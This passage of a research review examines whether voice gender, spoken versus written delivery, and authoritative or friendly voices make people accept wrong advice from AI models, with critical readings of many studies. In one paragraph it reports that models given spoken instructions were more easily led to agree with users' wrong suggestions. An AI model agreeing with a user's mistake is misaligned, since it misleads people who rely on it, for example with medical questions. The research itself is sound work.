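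| Study | Form of advice | Subject | Adviser that people trusted more |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Pak and colleagues (2014) | Text with a picture | Diabetes | Male, at some levels of reliability |
| Watkins (2021) | Voice | Diabetes | Younger female |
| Goodman and Mayhorn (2023) | Voice | Medication | Female |
| Goodman (2024) | Voice | Where to seek care | Younger male, by a small margin |

Familiarity might explain why people preferred female voices in the 2021 and 2023 studies. Siri, Alexa and Cortana all had young female voices when they became well known, and people tend to like things they have encountered before. If so, the preference should fade as companies offer more voices. Goodman's result would fit that prediction, but three studies with different tasks are too few to show a trend.

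Pak's study suggests that the effect of gender also depends on how often the adviser is right. People trusted an older man more than an older woman when the advice was 70% reliable, but they trusted a younger man more than a younger woman only when reliability fell to 45%. People may fall back on stereotypes when an adviser's record gives them reason to doubt the advice. That would be worrying, because gender would then have the most influence when the advice was worst.

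Pitch and gender can also have opposite effects on trust. Goodman cites one study in which listeners trusted recordings of women more than recordings of men, and another, using speech played backwards, in which they trusted low voices more than high ones. Both can be true if people trust women more overall but trust lower voices more within each sex. Designers therefore can't use Chan's finding that a low voice got more students to use hand sanitiser to choose between a man's voice and a woman's.

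### Matching the voice to the user

Giving users a voice of their own gender may not make them trust it more. Psychologists have found that people tend to like others who resemble them (similarity-attraction), but in Goodman's study, sharing a voice's gender and age group did not significantly predict trust in it. Goodman also cites Azevedo and colleagues (2018), who found that both men and women preferred a female agent to explain how to take their medication.

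People who felt more similar to a voice trusted it more, and this held for all four of Goodman's voices. In a study by Zhou and colleagues (2014), patients who felt more similar to an animated nurse that prepared them to leave hospital reported more trust and a stronger intention to follow its advice. Neither study can show that feeling similar causes trust, since people may feel more similar to a speaker because they already trust it.

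The similarity that matters may be personality. *Exploring the Interplay Between Voice, Personality, and Gender in Human-Agent Interactions* (2026) cites work by Nass and colleagues in which people were drawn to a computer with a personality like theirs, rather than one with a voice like theirs. In a 2001 experiment, Nass and Lee had extroverted and introverted synthetic voices recommend purchases. People found the voice that matched their personality more credible, and it had more influence on what they intended to buy.

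Voice cloning could match a listener's own voice much more closely than any of these experiments did, and the University of Cincinnati's *AI can clone your voice. Why that's powerful — and dangerous* (2026) links similar voices to greater persuasion. A cloned voice resembles the listener's in accent, rhythm and manner as well as gender, so it could be persuasive even if matching gender alone has no effect.

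Letting users pick a voice raises a different problem. *Behavioral Assurance for Socially Deployed AI Agents* (2026) describes a male-voiced AI agent for running events. A faculty member asked for a female alternative. People would be choosing purely on gender if both versions behaved identically, but designers who made the female version warmer or more deferential would be building in a stereotype.

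### Phone calls about politics

The best evidence on voice gender comes from an experiment that Ethan Busby of Brigham Young University and colleagues published in *PNAS* in 2026. They asked about 4,300 US adults for their views on government spending on national defence and on aid to the poor (Dolan, 2026, *Researchers used AI phone calls to test whether male voices are more*). Each person then took a phone call about one of these issues from an AI with a male or female voice. The researchers randomly assigned the issue and the voice, and balanced the groups by participants' gender and party.

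The calls lasted two or three minutes. According to Век's *Эксперимент с ИИ-звонками* (2026), a Russian newspaper's account of the study, software transcribed the person's speech, passed it to the language model GPT-4o, and read out the reply in one of 14 synthetic voices with various accents. The AI asked what the person thought and argued for the opposite. Participants knew in advance that they would be talking to an AI.

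This design solves a problem in earlier research. Men and women sometimes phrase their arguments differently, so when listeners respond differently to a man and a woman, the cause could be the voice or the words. Dolan notes that even trained actors struggle to keep such habits constant in a live conversation. Busby's callers all used the same prompt, regardless of voice. Using 14 voices also makes it less likely that one unusually clear or likeable speaker produced the result, as could have happened in Arrabito's experiment.

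The calls shifted people's views towards the AI's position, but male and female voices were about equally persuasive. With 4,300 people split evenly between them, chance alone would usually produce a gap of no more than 0.06 standard deviations. A tiny effect of voice gender could therefore have gone undetected, but an effect of 0.2 standard deviations would almost certainly have shown up.

People changed their views more on defence than on aid to the poor. The researchers assigned the topics at random, so the topic must have caused this difference, but with only two topics it is hard to know which feature of them mattered. Women also changed their views more than men. The researchers couldn't assign gender, so the reason may be something other than gender, such as how firmly the women and men in the study held their original opinions.

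### A penalty for female voices?

*The Sound of Persuasion*, an abstract the researchers posted on their lab's website before the paper came out, was less reassuring. It reported no overall effect of voice gender, but "important penalties" for female voices that took political positions at odds with gender stereotypes, and no such penalty for male voices. Preece's conference abstract, *Gender, Political Persuasion, and Generative AI*, uses the same wording.

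The published paper seems to keep this result in a weaker form. Век describes a small loss of persuasiveness in some cases where female voices argued for positions that people associate with men, but doesn't quantify it. It says the result came from an exploratory subgroup analysis and needs further testing. This caution is warranted because researchers who test enough subgroups will usually find an apparent effect by chance. If they test eight subgroups in which voice gender has no effect, they have about a one-in-three chance of at least one statistically significant result.

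The design also makes the penalty hard to interpret. The AI argued against whatever each person believed, so a female voice calling for more defence spending would have spoken only to people who didn't favour it. Comparing male and female voices within that group is fair, but comparing calls for more spending with calls for less also means comparing people who began with different views.

A real penalty could still exist even though voice gender had no overall effect. Suppose that female voices are less persuasive by 0.12 standard deviations in half the calls and no less persuasive in the rest. Their average disadvantage is then 0.06, which an experiment with 4,300 people would detect only about half the time. If the researchers looked only at the affected calls, they would find the penalty about 80% of the time. But to show that the penalty depends on the position, they would have to compare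 the two halves directly, and that comparison would again succeed only about half the time. (These figures ignore the precision gained by asking for people's views beforehand.)

Opposite effects of gender can also cancel out in an average across tasks. Joana Videira and DeAndrea found no overall preference for female or male AI assistants, even though the very feminine ones had the highest credibility on stereotypically feminine tasks and the lowest on stereotypically masculine ones.

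People also tend to think an assistant's gender should match the stereotype of the job. In *How Can I Help You?*, people judged what gender an assistant should have in various situations. Their answers were about three-quarters of a standard deviation more feminine for stereotypically feminine situations than for stereotypically masculine ones. The difference was larger among people who scored higher on a measure of hostile sexism. But these were opinions about who should do a job, and people may still follow good directions from a voice they consider unsuitable.

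In *Perceived gender and political persuasion*, a field experiment during the 2020 Democratic primaries, people discussed politics in a written chat using avatars that sometimes misrepresented their gender. Women presented as men did not become more influential, and may have become less so. The researchers suggest that influence depends partly on whether someone's way of arguing fits their perceived gender. A similar mismatch could have affected the results of Busby's calls if GPT-4o's way of arguing seemed more natural in some voices than in others.

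*The AI Voice Assortment Problem* (Jia, Hu and colleagues, 2025) reports five randomised field experiments with 123,946 chatbot sales calls to real customers. The voice's gender mattered only in combination with its emotional tone. Gentle and stern tones worked better than a flirtatious one, and statements worked better than questions. The effects also varied with the customer's gender, the price of the product, the type of city and whether the call came on a weekday, and no voice worked best everywhere. Some of these differences may be due to chance, because there are so many ways to divide up the calls.

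### From persuasion to advice

Results on political persuasion may not apply to advice. Busby's participants already had opinions on the issue, and the AI tried to change them. Someone who asks an assistant about a stomach ache wants an answer and may have no idea what is wrong. They can't easily judge the medical reasoning, so they may rely more on their impression of the speaker, including stereotypes about who sounds like a doctor. But someone in pain may also focus on the recommendation and hardly notice the voice.

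Neither Busby's experiment nor Goodman's can show whether a male or female voice leads people to accept more wrong advice. There is no correct amount to spend on defence, so a person who changed their mind after one of Busby's calls had not necessarily made a mistake. Goodman's experiment didn't vary whether the advice was right.

People seem to treat AI agents differently according to gender. *Female AI Agents Got Paid Less According To New Study* (Hill, 2026) describes research at the University of Limerick in which female-presenting AI agents received 10.25% less than male ones for identical work. *AI's assigned gender affects how we interact with it* (Bazazi, Karpus and Yasseri, 2025) cites evidence that an AI's gender can also affect people's willingness to donate money. But someone could pay a female agent less and still take its advice just as often.

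In *Is a joke funnier if it is told by a man?*, 966 people rated jokes told by AI-generated voices. The researchers used software to convert a woman's recordings into a male voice and a man's into a female voice, so that differences in timing and intonation couldn't explain the ratings. An experiment on advice could use the same method. It could record at least ten men and ten women giving right and wrong answers on subjects that people associate with men, with women or with neither, then convert every recording and let participants accept, reject or check each answer.

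The main obstacle is the number of people such a study would need. Suppose that on stereotypically masculine topics, people accept 40% of wrong advice from male voices and 35% from female voices, while on other topics they accept 40% from both. To have an 80% chance of detecting the gap on masculine topics, researchers would need about 2,900 judgements of wrong advice, each from a different person. To have the same chance of showing that the gap is larger on masculine topics than on others, they would need about 11,900 such judgements. Busby's experiment had about 4,300 participants, and Goodman's had 150.

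## Do people accept more wrong advice when they hear it than when they read it?

The experiments on gender compared one voice with another, but a developer first has to decide whether an assistant should speak or show its answer on a screen. Someone who reads that a stomach ache will probably pass can reread the sentence and notice the word "probably", while a listener would have to ask again.

There is decent evidence that people find wrong information a little more believable when they hear it than when they read it. It is much less clear whether they also act on it more often, and some experiments have found text more persuasive than speech.

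### Changing answers in a quiz

*Trust Me on This One* (Schreuter, van der Putten and Lamers, 2021) comes closest to testing this directly. In the study, 163 people took an online general-knowledge quiz with an assistant that offered hints. They had 30 seconds to answer each of 20 multiple-choice questions, then got a hint and could change their answer. 55 people read the hints, 54 heard them in a synthetic voice built into Mac computers, and 54 heard recordings of a voice actor, who sometimes added an "oh" or an "uhm". The researchers had written every hint in advance, so the assistant had no intelligence of its own.

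The hints were meant to make people doubt their first answers. When the question was how many rings are on the Olympic flag, which has five, the assistant said that the rings represent continents and that there are seven continents. When the question was which planet is third from the sun, it told people that it thought their answer was incorrect, even if they had chosen Earth.

People changed 19% of their answers after reading the hints, 23% after hearing the robotic voice and 30% after hearing the human one. Over 20 questions, that is an average of about four changed answers for people who read the hints and six for those who heard the human voice. Only the difference between text and the human voice was statistically significant, and it could plausibly be anywhere from about 1 to 20 percentage points.

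The experiment was too small to settle whether a human-sounding voice has more influence than a robotic one. If the seven-point gap between them was real, the researchers would have needed about 160 people per group, three times as many as they had, for an 80% chance of detecting it. They cite an earlier trivia experiment by Lee (2010) in which players went along with a human-sounding voice more often than with a robotic one.

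A bigger problem is that changing an answer wasn't always a mistake. Several of the published hints pointed to the correct answer, although Schreuter and colleagues write that the advice never did. People who thought Asia had the most countries learned that Africa has 54, which should have led them to the right answer. The researchers counted every change equally, whether from right to wrong or from wrong to right. Their result is evidence that a human voice increases deference, but it doesn't show how much of the increase was over-reliance.

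People who said they knew about AI changed their answers less often. The difference between text and the human voice was significant among the 119 people without such knowledge but not among the 32 with it. However, 32 people spread over three groups were probably too few to detect a difference even if there was one.

### Believing wrong information

In *Is Hearing Really Believing?*, Gaiser and Utz (2024) separated accurate from inaccurate information in two online experiments in Germany, each with about 400 people. Some participants read six answers laid out like search-engine results, and the others heard an Alexa voice read the same words. Three of the answers were accurate and three contained errors, such as advice to feed a wolf if you meet one. Participants rated each answer's credibility from 1 to 7.

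Some of the errors took no expert knowledge to spot. *Before buying a voice assistant for Christmas, you should worry about misinformation* (Utz, 2024) gives the example of an answer about appendicitis that listed the common symptoms and then stated that about 80% of people don't have them.

Listeners found inaccurate answers more credible than readers did in both experiments, rating them 5.48 versus 5.16 in the first and 5.56 versus 5.24 in the second. Accurate answers gained less from being heard, scoring 5.94 versus 5.84 in the second experiment. Listeners were therefore more trusting overall but distinguished less between accurate and inaccurate answers, with a gap of 0.38 points in that experiment compared with 0.60 for readers.

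The extra credibility of the inaccurate answers was slightly under a quarter of a standard deviation. If people's acceptance of wrong advice shifted by the same amount, it would rise from 40% to about 49%. That assumption is very uncertain, because participants only rated the answers and never had to decide whether to act on them.

The readers also believed they were testing a search engine, while the listeners believed they were testing a smart speaker. Many people have learned to be wary of search results, so some of the difference may come from the type of product rather than from sound.

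*Believing Anthropomorphism* had 2,165 American participants ask the same simulated AI system 20 set questions about health, medication, careers, travel and cooking. Everyone could read the answers on screen, and some also heard a synthetic voice speak them. Those who heard the voice rated the answers as more accurate. The difficulty of remembering speech can't explain this, since they had the text too. The voice may have made the system seem more like a person with a mind.

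But the voice had no overall effect on how trustworthy people found the system, how risky they thought it would be to rely on a wrong answer, or whether they said they would check the answer elsewhere. The last measure is the closest to over-reliance. The experiment didn't compare right answers with wrong ones, so it can't show whether the voice made people worse at noticing errors.

### Experiments in which speech had no advantage

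In an experiment with 450 people, Ischen and colleagues (*Is voice really persuasive?*, 2022) compared a text assistant with two spoken ones, one of which also displayed the conversation as text. To the researchers' surprise, people found the text assistant more human-like, and this was associated with a better opinion of the brand and a stronger intention to buy. Speech took more mental effort, and listeners became more aware that the assistant was trying to persuade them.

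Text seemed more human, perhaps because people in 2022 were used to typing messages to friends, while voice assistants still sounded stilted. With today's voices, speech might seem more human than text.

Voorveld and Araujo's *How Social Cues in Virtual Assistants Influence Concerns and Persuasion* found that recommendations were most persuasive as text on a phone screen. Its 180 participants worried most about security when the recommendation came from a smart speaker. By contrast, Stanford's business school describes studies by Mariadassou, Bechler and Levav in which people were more likely to follow recommendations for brownies, blenders and beer when they heard them than when they read them. Some of the recordings used a computer-generated voice.

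These experiments mostly concern shopping, where people know that someone may be trying to sell them something. A person asking about a stomach ache has less reason to be on guard. There is also no wrong choice of beer, so people who follow a beer recommendation more often are deferring to it but can't be over-relying on it.

In an experiment by Tessitore et al., people used ChatGPT by text or speech for tasks based on stories. The two groups didn't differ significantly in how truthful they found it or how much they doubted its accuracy. The speech group reported more general trust in technology, but that was one of nine questions, so the difference could easily be due to chance.

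### Why speech is harder to check

Listeners have to remember what they heard while they judge it. Kurt Munz of Bocconi University and Vicki Morwitz of Columbia tested how this affects decisions in studies with more than 4,000 people. In one study, which Munz describes in *When a Voice Guides Our Choice*, people heard or read how a multivitamin's ingredients compared with recommended amounts. Readers quickly saw whether the vitamin was better or worse than it should be. Listeners had more trouble keeping track of the details, and their ratings were closer to the middle.

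This fits the narrower gap between accurate and inaccurate answers in Gaiser and Utz's experiments. If listeners can't compare the details, they judge bad advice less harshly and good advice less favorably.

But listeners don't necessarily accept more advice. In another of Munz and Morwitz's studies, people reordering snack bars learned that their usual product was unavailable and were offered a larger, more nutritious and better-reviewed replacement. Most people who read the offer accepted it, but those who heard it were significantly less likely to. Perhaps people who can't tell whether advice is good do what they would have done without it. Someone buying snack bars has a usual brand to stick with, but someone with an unfamiliar pain may have no plan and so go along with the assistant.

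Wording can make up for some of this. Listeners did better when the offer stated the comparison outright, for example that the new bar had ten more grams of protein than the old one. A medical assistant could similarly say that a dose is half the daily maximum, so the listener doesn't have to remember both numbers.

Spoken answers also often come without links. *Is That Clear?* (2026) cites research in which explanations made people rely more on an AI's answers, while sources helped them reject wrong ones. A missing source may not lower listeners' trust. In Gaiser and Utz's first experiment, readers trusted an answer without a source about as little as one from a poor source, but listeners trusted it as much as one from a good source. The second experiment found the same for listeners, but readers didn't mark down answers without a source either. Utz overstates the readers' caution by describing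 it as a finding of both experiments.

Listeners may check advice less often than readers because checking takes them longer. Suppose a user wants to confirm one number in an assistant's 200-word answer. A reader can find it in about five seconds, but a voice speaking 160 words a minute would take 75 seconds to repeat the whole answer. If missing a mistake would waste ten minutes of the user's time, checking saves time on average for the reader when the chance of a mistake is above 0.8%, and for the listener only when it is above 12.5%. If the actual chance is 5%, it makes sense for the reader to check but not the listener, even if they trust the assistant equally. A listener can shorten the check by asking the assistant to repeat only the number, but that won't help if the number was wrong the first time.

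Shi and Xue (2026), in *Voice Modality, Engagement, and Trust Calibration in Human-AI Co-Creation*, suggest that speech may also give people a false sense of having thought carefully, because talking feels easy, while typing slows them down enough to make them think. In a pilot study, people working with an AI produced significantly worse work on tasks with set rules when they used voice.

The pilot only weakly supports the explanation. The gap between how much people trusted the AI and how much trust was warranted grew as predicted, but the researchers don't report a significant difference. People using voice also gave their instructions in fragments, so the work may have been worse because the AI had poorer instructions rather than because people were less critical of its output.

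In *Voice-based debate with an AI adversary is associated with increased divergent ideation* (2026), spoken debates covered a wider range of ideas than written ones, even after the researchers adjusted for the spoken debates' higher word count. Speaking therefore doesn't always make people think less. But this result may not apply to advice, because people asking for advice usually aren't looking for reasons to disagree with the AI, as debaters are.

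### Blind users

Many blind people hear written answers through a screen reader, which speaks the text aloud. They can go back over an answer, but doing so takes them longer than it takes a sighted reader.

Blind participants in *Finding the Signal in the Noise* (2026) said they check an AI's technical instructions by carrying out a step, listening to the screen reader, and often retracing the step to make sure nothing has broken. This can take them minutes, while a sighted person can do the same check in seconds.

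In *Say It My Way* (2026), blind users were content with short answers when little was at stake, but for medication labels or medical reports they preferred to ask a sighted person or compare several AI tools. A participant in *Explainable AI for Blind and Low-Vision Users* (2026) also insisted on double-checking anything to do with medicine.

Small errors may do more to distort users' judgement of the AI. When an AI misread a picture, participants in that study often blamed their own camera angle or lighting. People who blame themselves for an AI's mistakes don't learn how unreliable it is, so they may trust it too much when the stakes are higher.

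Liu, Dua and colleagues (2026), in *I didn't know how to read a map, but now I can*, tried to make spoken answers easier to check. Their system turns a laptop's trackpad into a map that vibrates when the user's finger is on a building. The user can ask aloud where the theatre is, then feel for it in the direction the AI gives. The AI's answers matched the map on 83% of 393 test questions, and on at least 95% of those about direction and distance. Fourteen blind and low-vision people tried the system and used touch to check spoken directions. That is too few to estimate how many mistakes the method would catch, but the study shows that a spoken answer can come with a quick check that doesn't require sight.

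### Are the spoken answers themselves less accurate?

People could accept the same share of wrong advice whether they hear it or read it, but still accept more wrong advice from a voice assistant if it makes more mistakes. In September 2025, voice systems looked much less accurate than text models. In *Voice Evaluation of Reasoning Ability*, Lin, Hu and colleagues (2025) tested 12 voice systems and several text models on 2,931 questions. The table compares OpenAI's voice model at the time with two of its text models.

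| Share of questions answered correctly | GPT-5, text (low effort) | GPT-4o, text | GPT-realtime, voice |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Competition mathematics | 74.8% | 10.4% | 6.1% |
| Graduate-level science | 42.2% | 21.7% | 13.0% |
| Factual questions | 48.3% | 37.5% | 27.4% |
| Finding information on the web | 12.3% | 0.8% | 0.8% |
| Tracking details in long documents | 80.8% | 12.2% | 9.3% |
| Average | 51.7% | 16.5% | 11.3% |

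Lin and colleagues emphasise the gap between the voice model and GPT-5, but much of it seems to have arisen because GPT-5 could reason at length before answering and the voice model couldn't. GPT-4o, an older text model, did only about five percentage points better than the voice model on average. The researchers caution that they compared different commercial systems and can't isolate the effect of voice.

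They explain the gap by noting that a text model can work through a problem and correct itself before it shows an answer, while a voice model has to start talking almost at once and can't take back what it has said. The commercial voice models also tended to finish their answers fluently even when they were wrong, so a listener wouldn't have heard any sign of the error.

One way round this is to have a slower model work out the answer and a faster one speak it. A system the researchers built this way with GPT-5 scored 59.1% on mathematics but took an average of 10.5 seconds to start answering. It scored only 0.2% on long documents, where answers had to match the text exactly. ChatGPT's voice mode now similarly passes harder questions to a larger model, so the 2025 figures are a poor guide to what its users hear today.

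Results from 2026 are mixed on whether AI models perform worse with voice than with text. In *τ-Voice* (2026), a March benchmark, voice agents completed 42% to 68% of tasks with clean audio, and 29% to 43% with background noise, varied accents and natural turn-taking. The text models completed 76% and 82%. In June, *IHBench* (2026) tested how well voice agents carry on after an interruption. Six versions of Google's Gemini performed about the same, within two percentage points, whether they received the user's words as audio or as a transcript. Nine versions of open-weight models, which anyone can download, scored about eight points lower on task completion with audio.

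The size of the gap also depends on the type of question. All four models in *Geometric Alignment without Functional Equivalence* (2026) were less accurate on spoken questions than on written ones, but one kind of logic puzzle accounted for most of the difference in one set of tests. All three sets of results came out before GPT-6 models began to power ChatGPT Voice in September.

Speaking to a model may also make it more likely to agree with the user's mistakes. *Hearing is Believing?* (2026) measured how easily a user's wrong suggestion misled AI models on school mathematics problems. GPT-4o-Mini's score for being misled rose from 2.19 with written instructions to 14.43 with spoken ones. If newer models behave similarly with medical questions, they may be more likely to wrongly agree with someone who says "it's just indigestion, isn't it?" than with someone who types it.

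A voice system can also find the right answer but say it incorrectly. *EVA-Bench* (2026) checks for errors such as a garbled flight number or a missing digit in a price. A similar error in a dose of medicine could be dangerous, and the listener may have nothing to check it against.

### Four weeks of talking to a chatbot

Most of these experiments lasted only minutes, and people may respond differently to a voice they know well. In *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use*, Fang, Liu and colleagues (2025) had 981 people use ChatGPT for at least five minutes a day for 28 days. They randomly assigned participants to text, a neutral, professional voice, or a more expressive, engaging voice. They also assigned each person to personal topics, impersonal topics or topics of their choice.

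After adjusting for time spent with the chatbot, the researchers found that people in both voice groups were slightly less lonely and less emotionally dependent on it than people who typed. On a scale from 1 to 5, emotional dependence was 0.07 points lower with the neutral voice and 0.11 points lower with the engaging one. These advantages shrank with heavier use. Heavy users of the neutral voice socialised less with other people than heavy users of text, and their chatbot use was more compulsive or harmful.

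Adjusting for time may make the voices look better than they are. People spent an average of 4.35 minutes a day with the text version, 5.56 with the neutral voice and 6.16 with the engaging one, and longer use was associated with more loneliness and dependence. If a voice leads people to talk for longer, the extra time is part of its effect, and the adjustment removes it. The instructions for the two voices also changed what the chatbot said, so the trial can't separate the effect of an expressive tone from that of friendlier words.

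Emotional dependence is also different from deference to advice. Fang and colleagues measured whether people felt they needed the chatbot and were distressed without it, but didn't test whether they accepted wrong advice. Someone could miss a chatbot badly and still ignore its advice, or follow all of its advice without feeling attached to it.

It may still affect where people go for advice. In *AI emotional support is better only when chosen*, Shi, Fang and colleagues (2026) analysed a 28-day study of the same size and found that people became more willing to discuss personal matters with AI, and less willing to discuss them with other people, only if their daily conversations were about personal topics. Someone who stops mentioning their stomach ache to friends loses an easy way to find out that the assistant was wrong.

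### An experiment that could settle the question

A fair test would give people the same advice from the same assistant, either spoken or written, with half of it wrong. For the errors, it could follow *Behavioral Indicators of Overreliance During Interaction with Conversational Language Models* (2026), which planted plausible misinformation in a chatbot's answers and measured how much of it ended up in participants' finished work. Participants had a search engine open beside the chatbot, so they could have caught the mistakes.

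To make the comparison fair, the written advice would appear phrase by phrase at the speed of the voice and then vanish. Half of the listeners and half of the readers would have a button that brought back the full text with links to sources, and the rest would rely on memory. Everyone could accept the advice, reject it or look it up, and would earn money for good decisions. The researchers would hold back the right answers until the end, since Jones and colleagues found that people who get feedback quickly learn which AI to believe.

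If listeners accepted more wrong advice than readers even with the button, the voice itself would be making people more credulous or less attentive. If they did so only without the button, listeners would be having more trouble than readers remembering the advice, and a transcript would fix that. If listeners and readers accepted equal amounts of wrong advice, and both accepted less with the button, the problem with speech would be that it disappears, and disappearing text would be just as bad.

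The researchers should also record how often people press the button. If listeners could bring back the text but seldom did, they would need a reason to check, and a transcript alone wouldn't help them much. Gaiser and Utz's ratings suggest a rise in acceptance of wrong advice from 40% to 49%. To have an 80% chance of detecting a rise of that size, the experiment would need about 480 people in each of the four groups, with one judgement of wrong advice from each person. A second version could replace the lifelike voice with a robotic one to answer the question that Schreuter's experiment was too small to settle.

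## Do authoritative, confident or friendly voices win acceptance for wrong advice?

A developer who gives an assistant a voice also has to choose its manner. It could sound like a consultant, like someone sure of the answer, or like a friend. The voice, the wording and the role the assistant claims can each create these impressions. The person with the stomach ache might hear "take an antacid" in a low, steady voice, from an assistant called Doctor, or after "Oh no, that sounds miserable!"

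The most striking result is for an authoritative voice, but it comes from only 36 people. There is stronger evidence that friendliness leads people to accept wrong answers, although it comes from written conversations rather than speech.

### An authoritative voice

In *The Manipulative Power of Voice Characteristics*, Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2025) tested synthetic female voices speaking Mandarin. Their 36 participants, aged about 23 on average, used a website that answered questions and recommended products aloud. In some tasks, participants chose from several options, one of which the researchers wanted them to pick. In the question-answering tasks, that option was false.

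Participants picked the false answer 22.7% of the time when the voice was neutral and 77.3% of the time when it was authoritative. The researchers designed the authoritative voice to be slow, low and clearly enunciated. In the shopping tasks, it raised choices of the target product from 2.9% to 35.3%, and an exaggerated version raised them to 61.7%.

Zhang and colleagues describe the last result as an increase of 2,027.6%. That figure is so large mainly because the starting rate was only 2.9%, which equals one choice in 34. If one more person had picked the target when the voice was neutral, the increase would have been about 950%. The rise in percentage points is a better guide because it would have barely changed, from 59 to 56.

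The question-answering samples were also small. The two percentages match 5 and 17 choices out of 22. If those were the counts, the true rise could plausibly be from about 30 to 80 percentage points. Even 30 would be a very large effect, so chance is unlikely to explain all of the observed rise.

Something other than authority might explain the effect, though. The researchers adjusted the texts slightly to suit each voice, so the wording may have contributed. Participants who heard the same neutral voice also picked the false answer at different rates, 22.7% in the comparison with the authoritative voice and 34.8% in the comparison with a friendly one. That gap must come from differences in the materials or from chance.

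The target was also one of several options, so it would have stood out if it was the only one read in a special voice. People may pick an option that stands out without finding it more believable. Other styles had a similar effect, which fits this explanation. An emotional voice raised choices of the false answer from 27.2% to 81.8%, slightly more than the authoritative voice did, and a friendly voice raised them to 55.9%.

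In other tasks, participants rated how much they trusted a piece of false information on a seven-point scale, with no competing options. Most of the special voices lowered trust in the false information in these tasks.

| Voice | Trust in environmental claims: neutral voice, then this one | Trust in health information: neutral voice, then this one |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Emotional | 4.97, 5.20 | 4.41, 3.47 |
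| Friendly | 4.91, 4.42 | 4.27, 3.73 |
| Urgent | 4.78, 3.85 | Not tested |
| Uncertain | Not tested | 4.52, 4.67 |
| Authoritative | Not tested | Not tested |

If the emotional and friendly voices had made false statements more convincing, trust should have risen in these tasks as well. The comparison isn't clean, because the multiple-choice questions were on a different topic, politics, but it suggests that at least part of the jump in choices came from those voices standing out. The researchers never tested the authoritative voice on a claim shown alone, which is how most people get advice from an assistant.

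It is also unclear which feature made the voice authoritative. Its average pitch was 238 hertz, only slightly below the neutral voice's 248. The friendly voice was supposed to be higher but averaged 225, so low pitch can't have set the authoritative voice apart. Asked afterwards to identify the styles, participants found authority the hardest to recognise, at 67% correct. They may have responded to the authority without being able to name it, or they may just have liked a lively voice.

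### Two voices in competition

In an earlier experiment that also compared two voices, *Impact of Voice Fidelity on Decision Making*, Dubiel, Sergeeva and Leiva (2024) had 101 people choose between pairs of meals described aloud. For 73 of them, an older type of synthetic voice described one meal in each pair and a more natural, neural voice described the other. The remaining 28 heard only the older voice.

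People tended to choose the meal that the natural voice described, and the effect was small to medium. The researchers balanced which voice described which meal, so differences between the meals probably don't explain the effect.

The voices differed in speed and pitch as well as naturalness. The older one spoke at 100 words a minute with an average pitch of 93 hertz, while the natural ones spoke at 150 and 180 words a minute and were higher and more varied in pitch. The slow, low voice did worse in this experiment, which suggests that slowness and a low pitch are not enough to give a voice authority. Speaking so slowly may simply have made it tedious.

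Participants rated the way the assistant presented the meals as the least important of seven influences on their choices, behind ingredients, health and familiarity. Those who rated it higher weren't significantly more likely to choose the meals presented in the natural voice. Dubiel and colleagues conclude that people may underestimate how much a voice affects them, but don't say that people are unaware of this effect.

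As with the beer recommendations, there was no wrong choice here. An ordinary assistant also uses the same voice for every option, so the result matters more for assistants that offer services from several companies, each with its own voice. Dubiel and colleagues imagine a company that sells a subscription in an appealing voice and transfers anyone who wants to cancel to a less attractive one.

### Calling the assistant a doctor

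An assistant's name and picture can also suggest authority, even when its voice stays the same. In Zhong and Ma (2022), *Effects of communication style, anthropomorphic setting and individual differences on older adults*, 106 people in a Chinese city, with an average age of 72, asked two voice assistants about diet, exercise and colds. One was called Xiao Li, a typical name for a Chinese voice assistant, and the other was called Doctor Li. A cartoon showed Doctor Li in a medical uniform with a card giving her job and workplace. Both assistants gave the same answers in the same synthetic voice.

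On a five-point scale, participants rated their trust in Doctor Li's ability at 4.25 and in Xiao Li's at 3.78. Ratings of their integrity differed by about as much. One participant explained that Doctor Li had graduated from a medical university and had experience, although this background was fictional.

People with the least experience of technology may be the most impressed by a title. Participants answered questions about the assistant's usefulness and their intention to use it, which measured their willingness to accept it. Scores were 0.65 points higher for Doctor Li among people who never used digital devices, and 0.17 points higher among daily users. However, only 11 people never used such devices, and daily users' ratings were already high, which left less room for a rise.

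Zhong and Ma's design probably exaggerates the effect, because every participant used both assistants. Someone who has just rated Xiao Li and then uses an identical Doctor Li can guess what the researchers are testing, and may feel that a doctor should score higher. Two interviewees said there was no difference because the answers were so fixed.

The study measured trust in the assistant as a whole, so it can't show whether a title makes people accept bad advice. One of the scripted answers, taken from traditional beliefs about diet, was that lamb and chestnuts should not be eaten together. If the researchers had asked whether participants believed that answer and would follow it, they could have compared the doctor's influence on doubtful advice with her influence on sound advice.

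Unlike a low voice, a title such as "Doctor" is a factual claim about medical training, and it can be false. A listener who trusts "Doctor Li" more is responding sensibly, because the title would be good evidence if it were true, so the fault lies with whoever chose the name.

### Sounding sure

A speaker who sounds authoritative seems worth listening to in general, while one who sounds confident seems sure of this particular answer. Listeners judge confidence partly from intonation. In English, statements tend to end on a falling pitch and many questions on a rising one, so "It's indigestion" with a rise at the end sounds like a request for agreement. *Gender stereotypes and social perception of vocal confidence is mitigated by salience* (Roche, Asaro and colleagues, 2023) describes earlier work which found that both men and women end on a rise when they want to sound unsure and on a fall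 when they want to sound sure.

In an experiment with about 200 students, Roche and colleagues found that listeners who heard only one voice rated rising intonation as less confident in a woman's voice than in a male-pitched one. The difference disappeared when listeners heard several speakers. Hearing one voice is closer to everyday use of an AI assistant, which usually has only one.

Pace matters too, but the evidence on it is less consistent. *How do voice acoustics affect the perceived trustworthiness of a speaker?* (Maltezou-Papastylianou, Scherer and Paulmann, 2025) reviewed 24 studies of human and synthetic voices. In public speaking, listeners tended to trust faster speakers more, and earlier research suggests that this is because fast speech seems knowledgeable. Yet Zhang's authoritative voice was slower than the neutral one. Perhaps people hear hesitation as doubt, so speakers who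 don't stumble seem to know the material whether they talk quickly or slowly.

Findings on pitch alone were mixed. English-speaking listeners who rated a short greeting tended to trust higher voices, but people who had to choose between two recordings preferred the lower one. Listeners in a simulated fire trusted a high, fast voice. In studies of spoken health advice, listeners seemed to prefer lower, slower and quieter voices, but the preference wasn't statistically significant. Maltezou-Papastylianou and colleagues found that results made more sense when researchers considered several features of a voice together, along with the situation.

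So a developer can't make an assistant sound trustworthy just by lowering its pitch, and a regulator couldn't prevent manipulation by limiting pitch. The review also provides little evidence about whether people accept wrong advice, because most of the studies measured how trustworthy a voice sounded. Only six of the 24 clearly defined trust.

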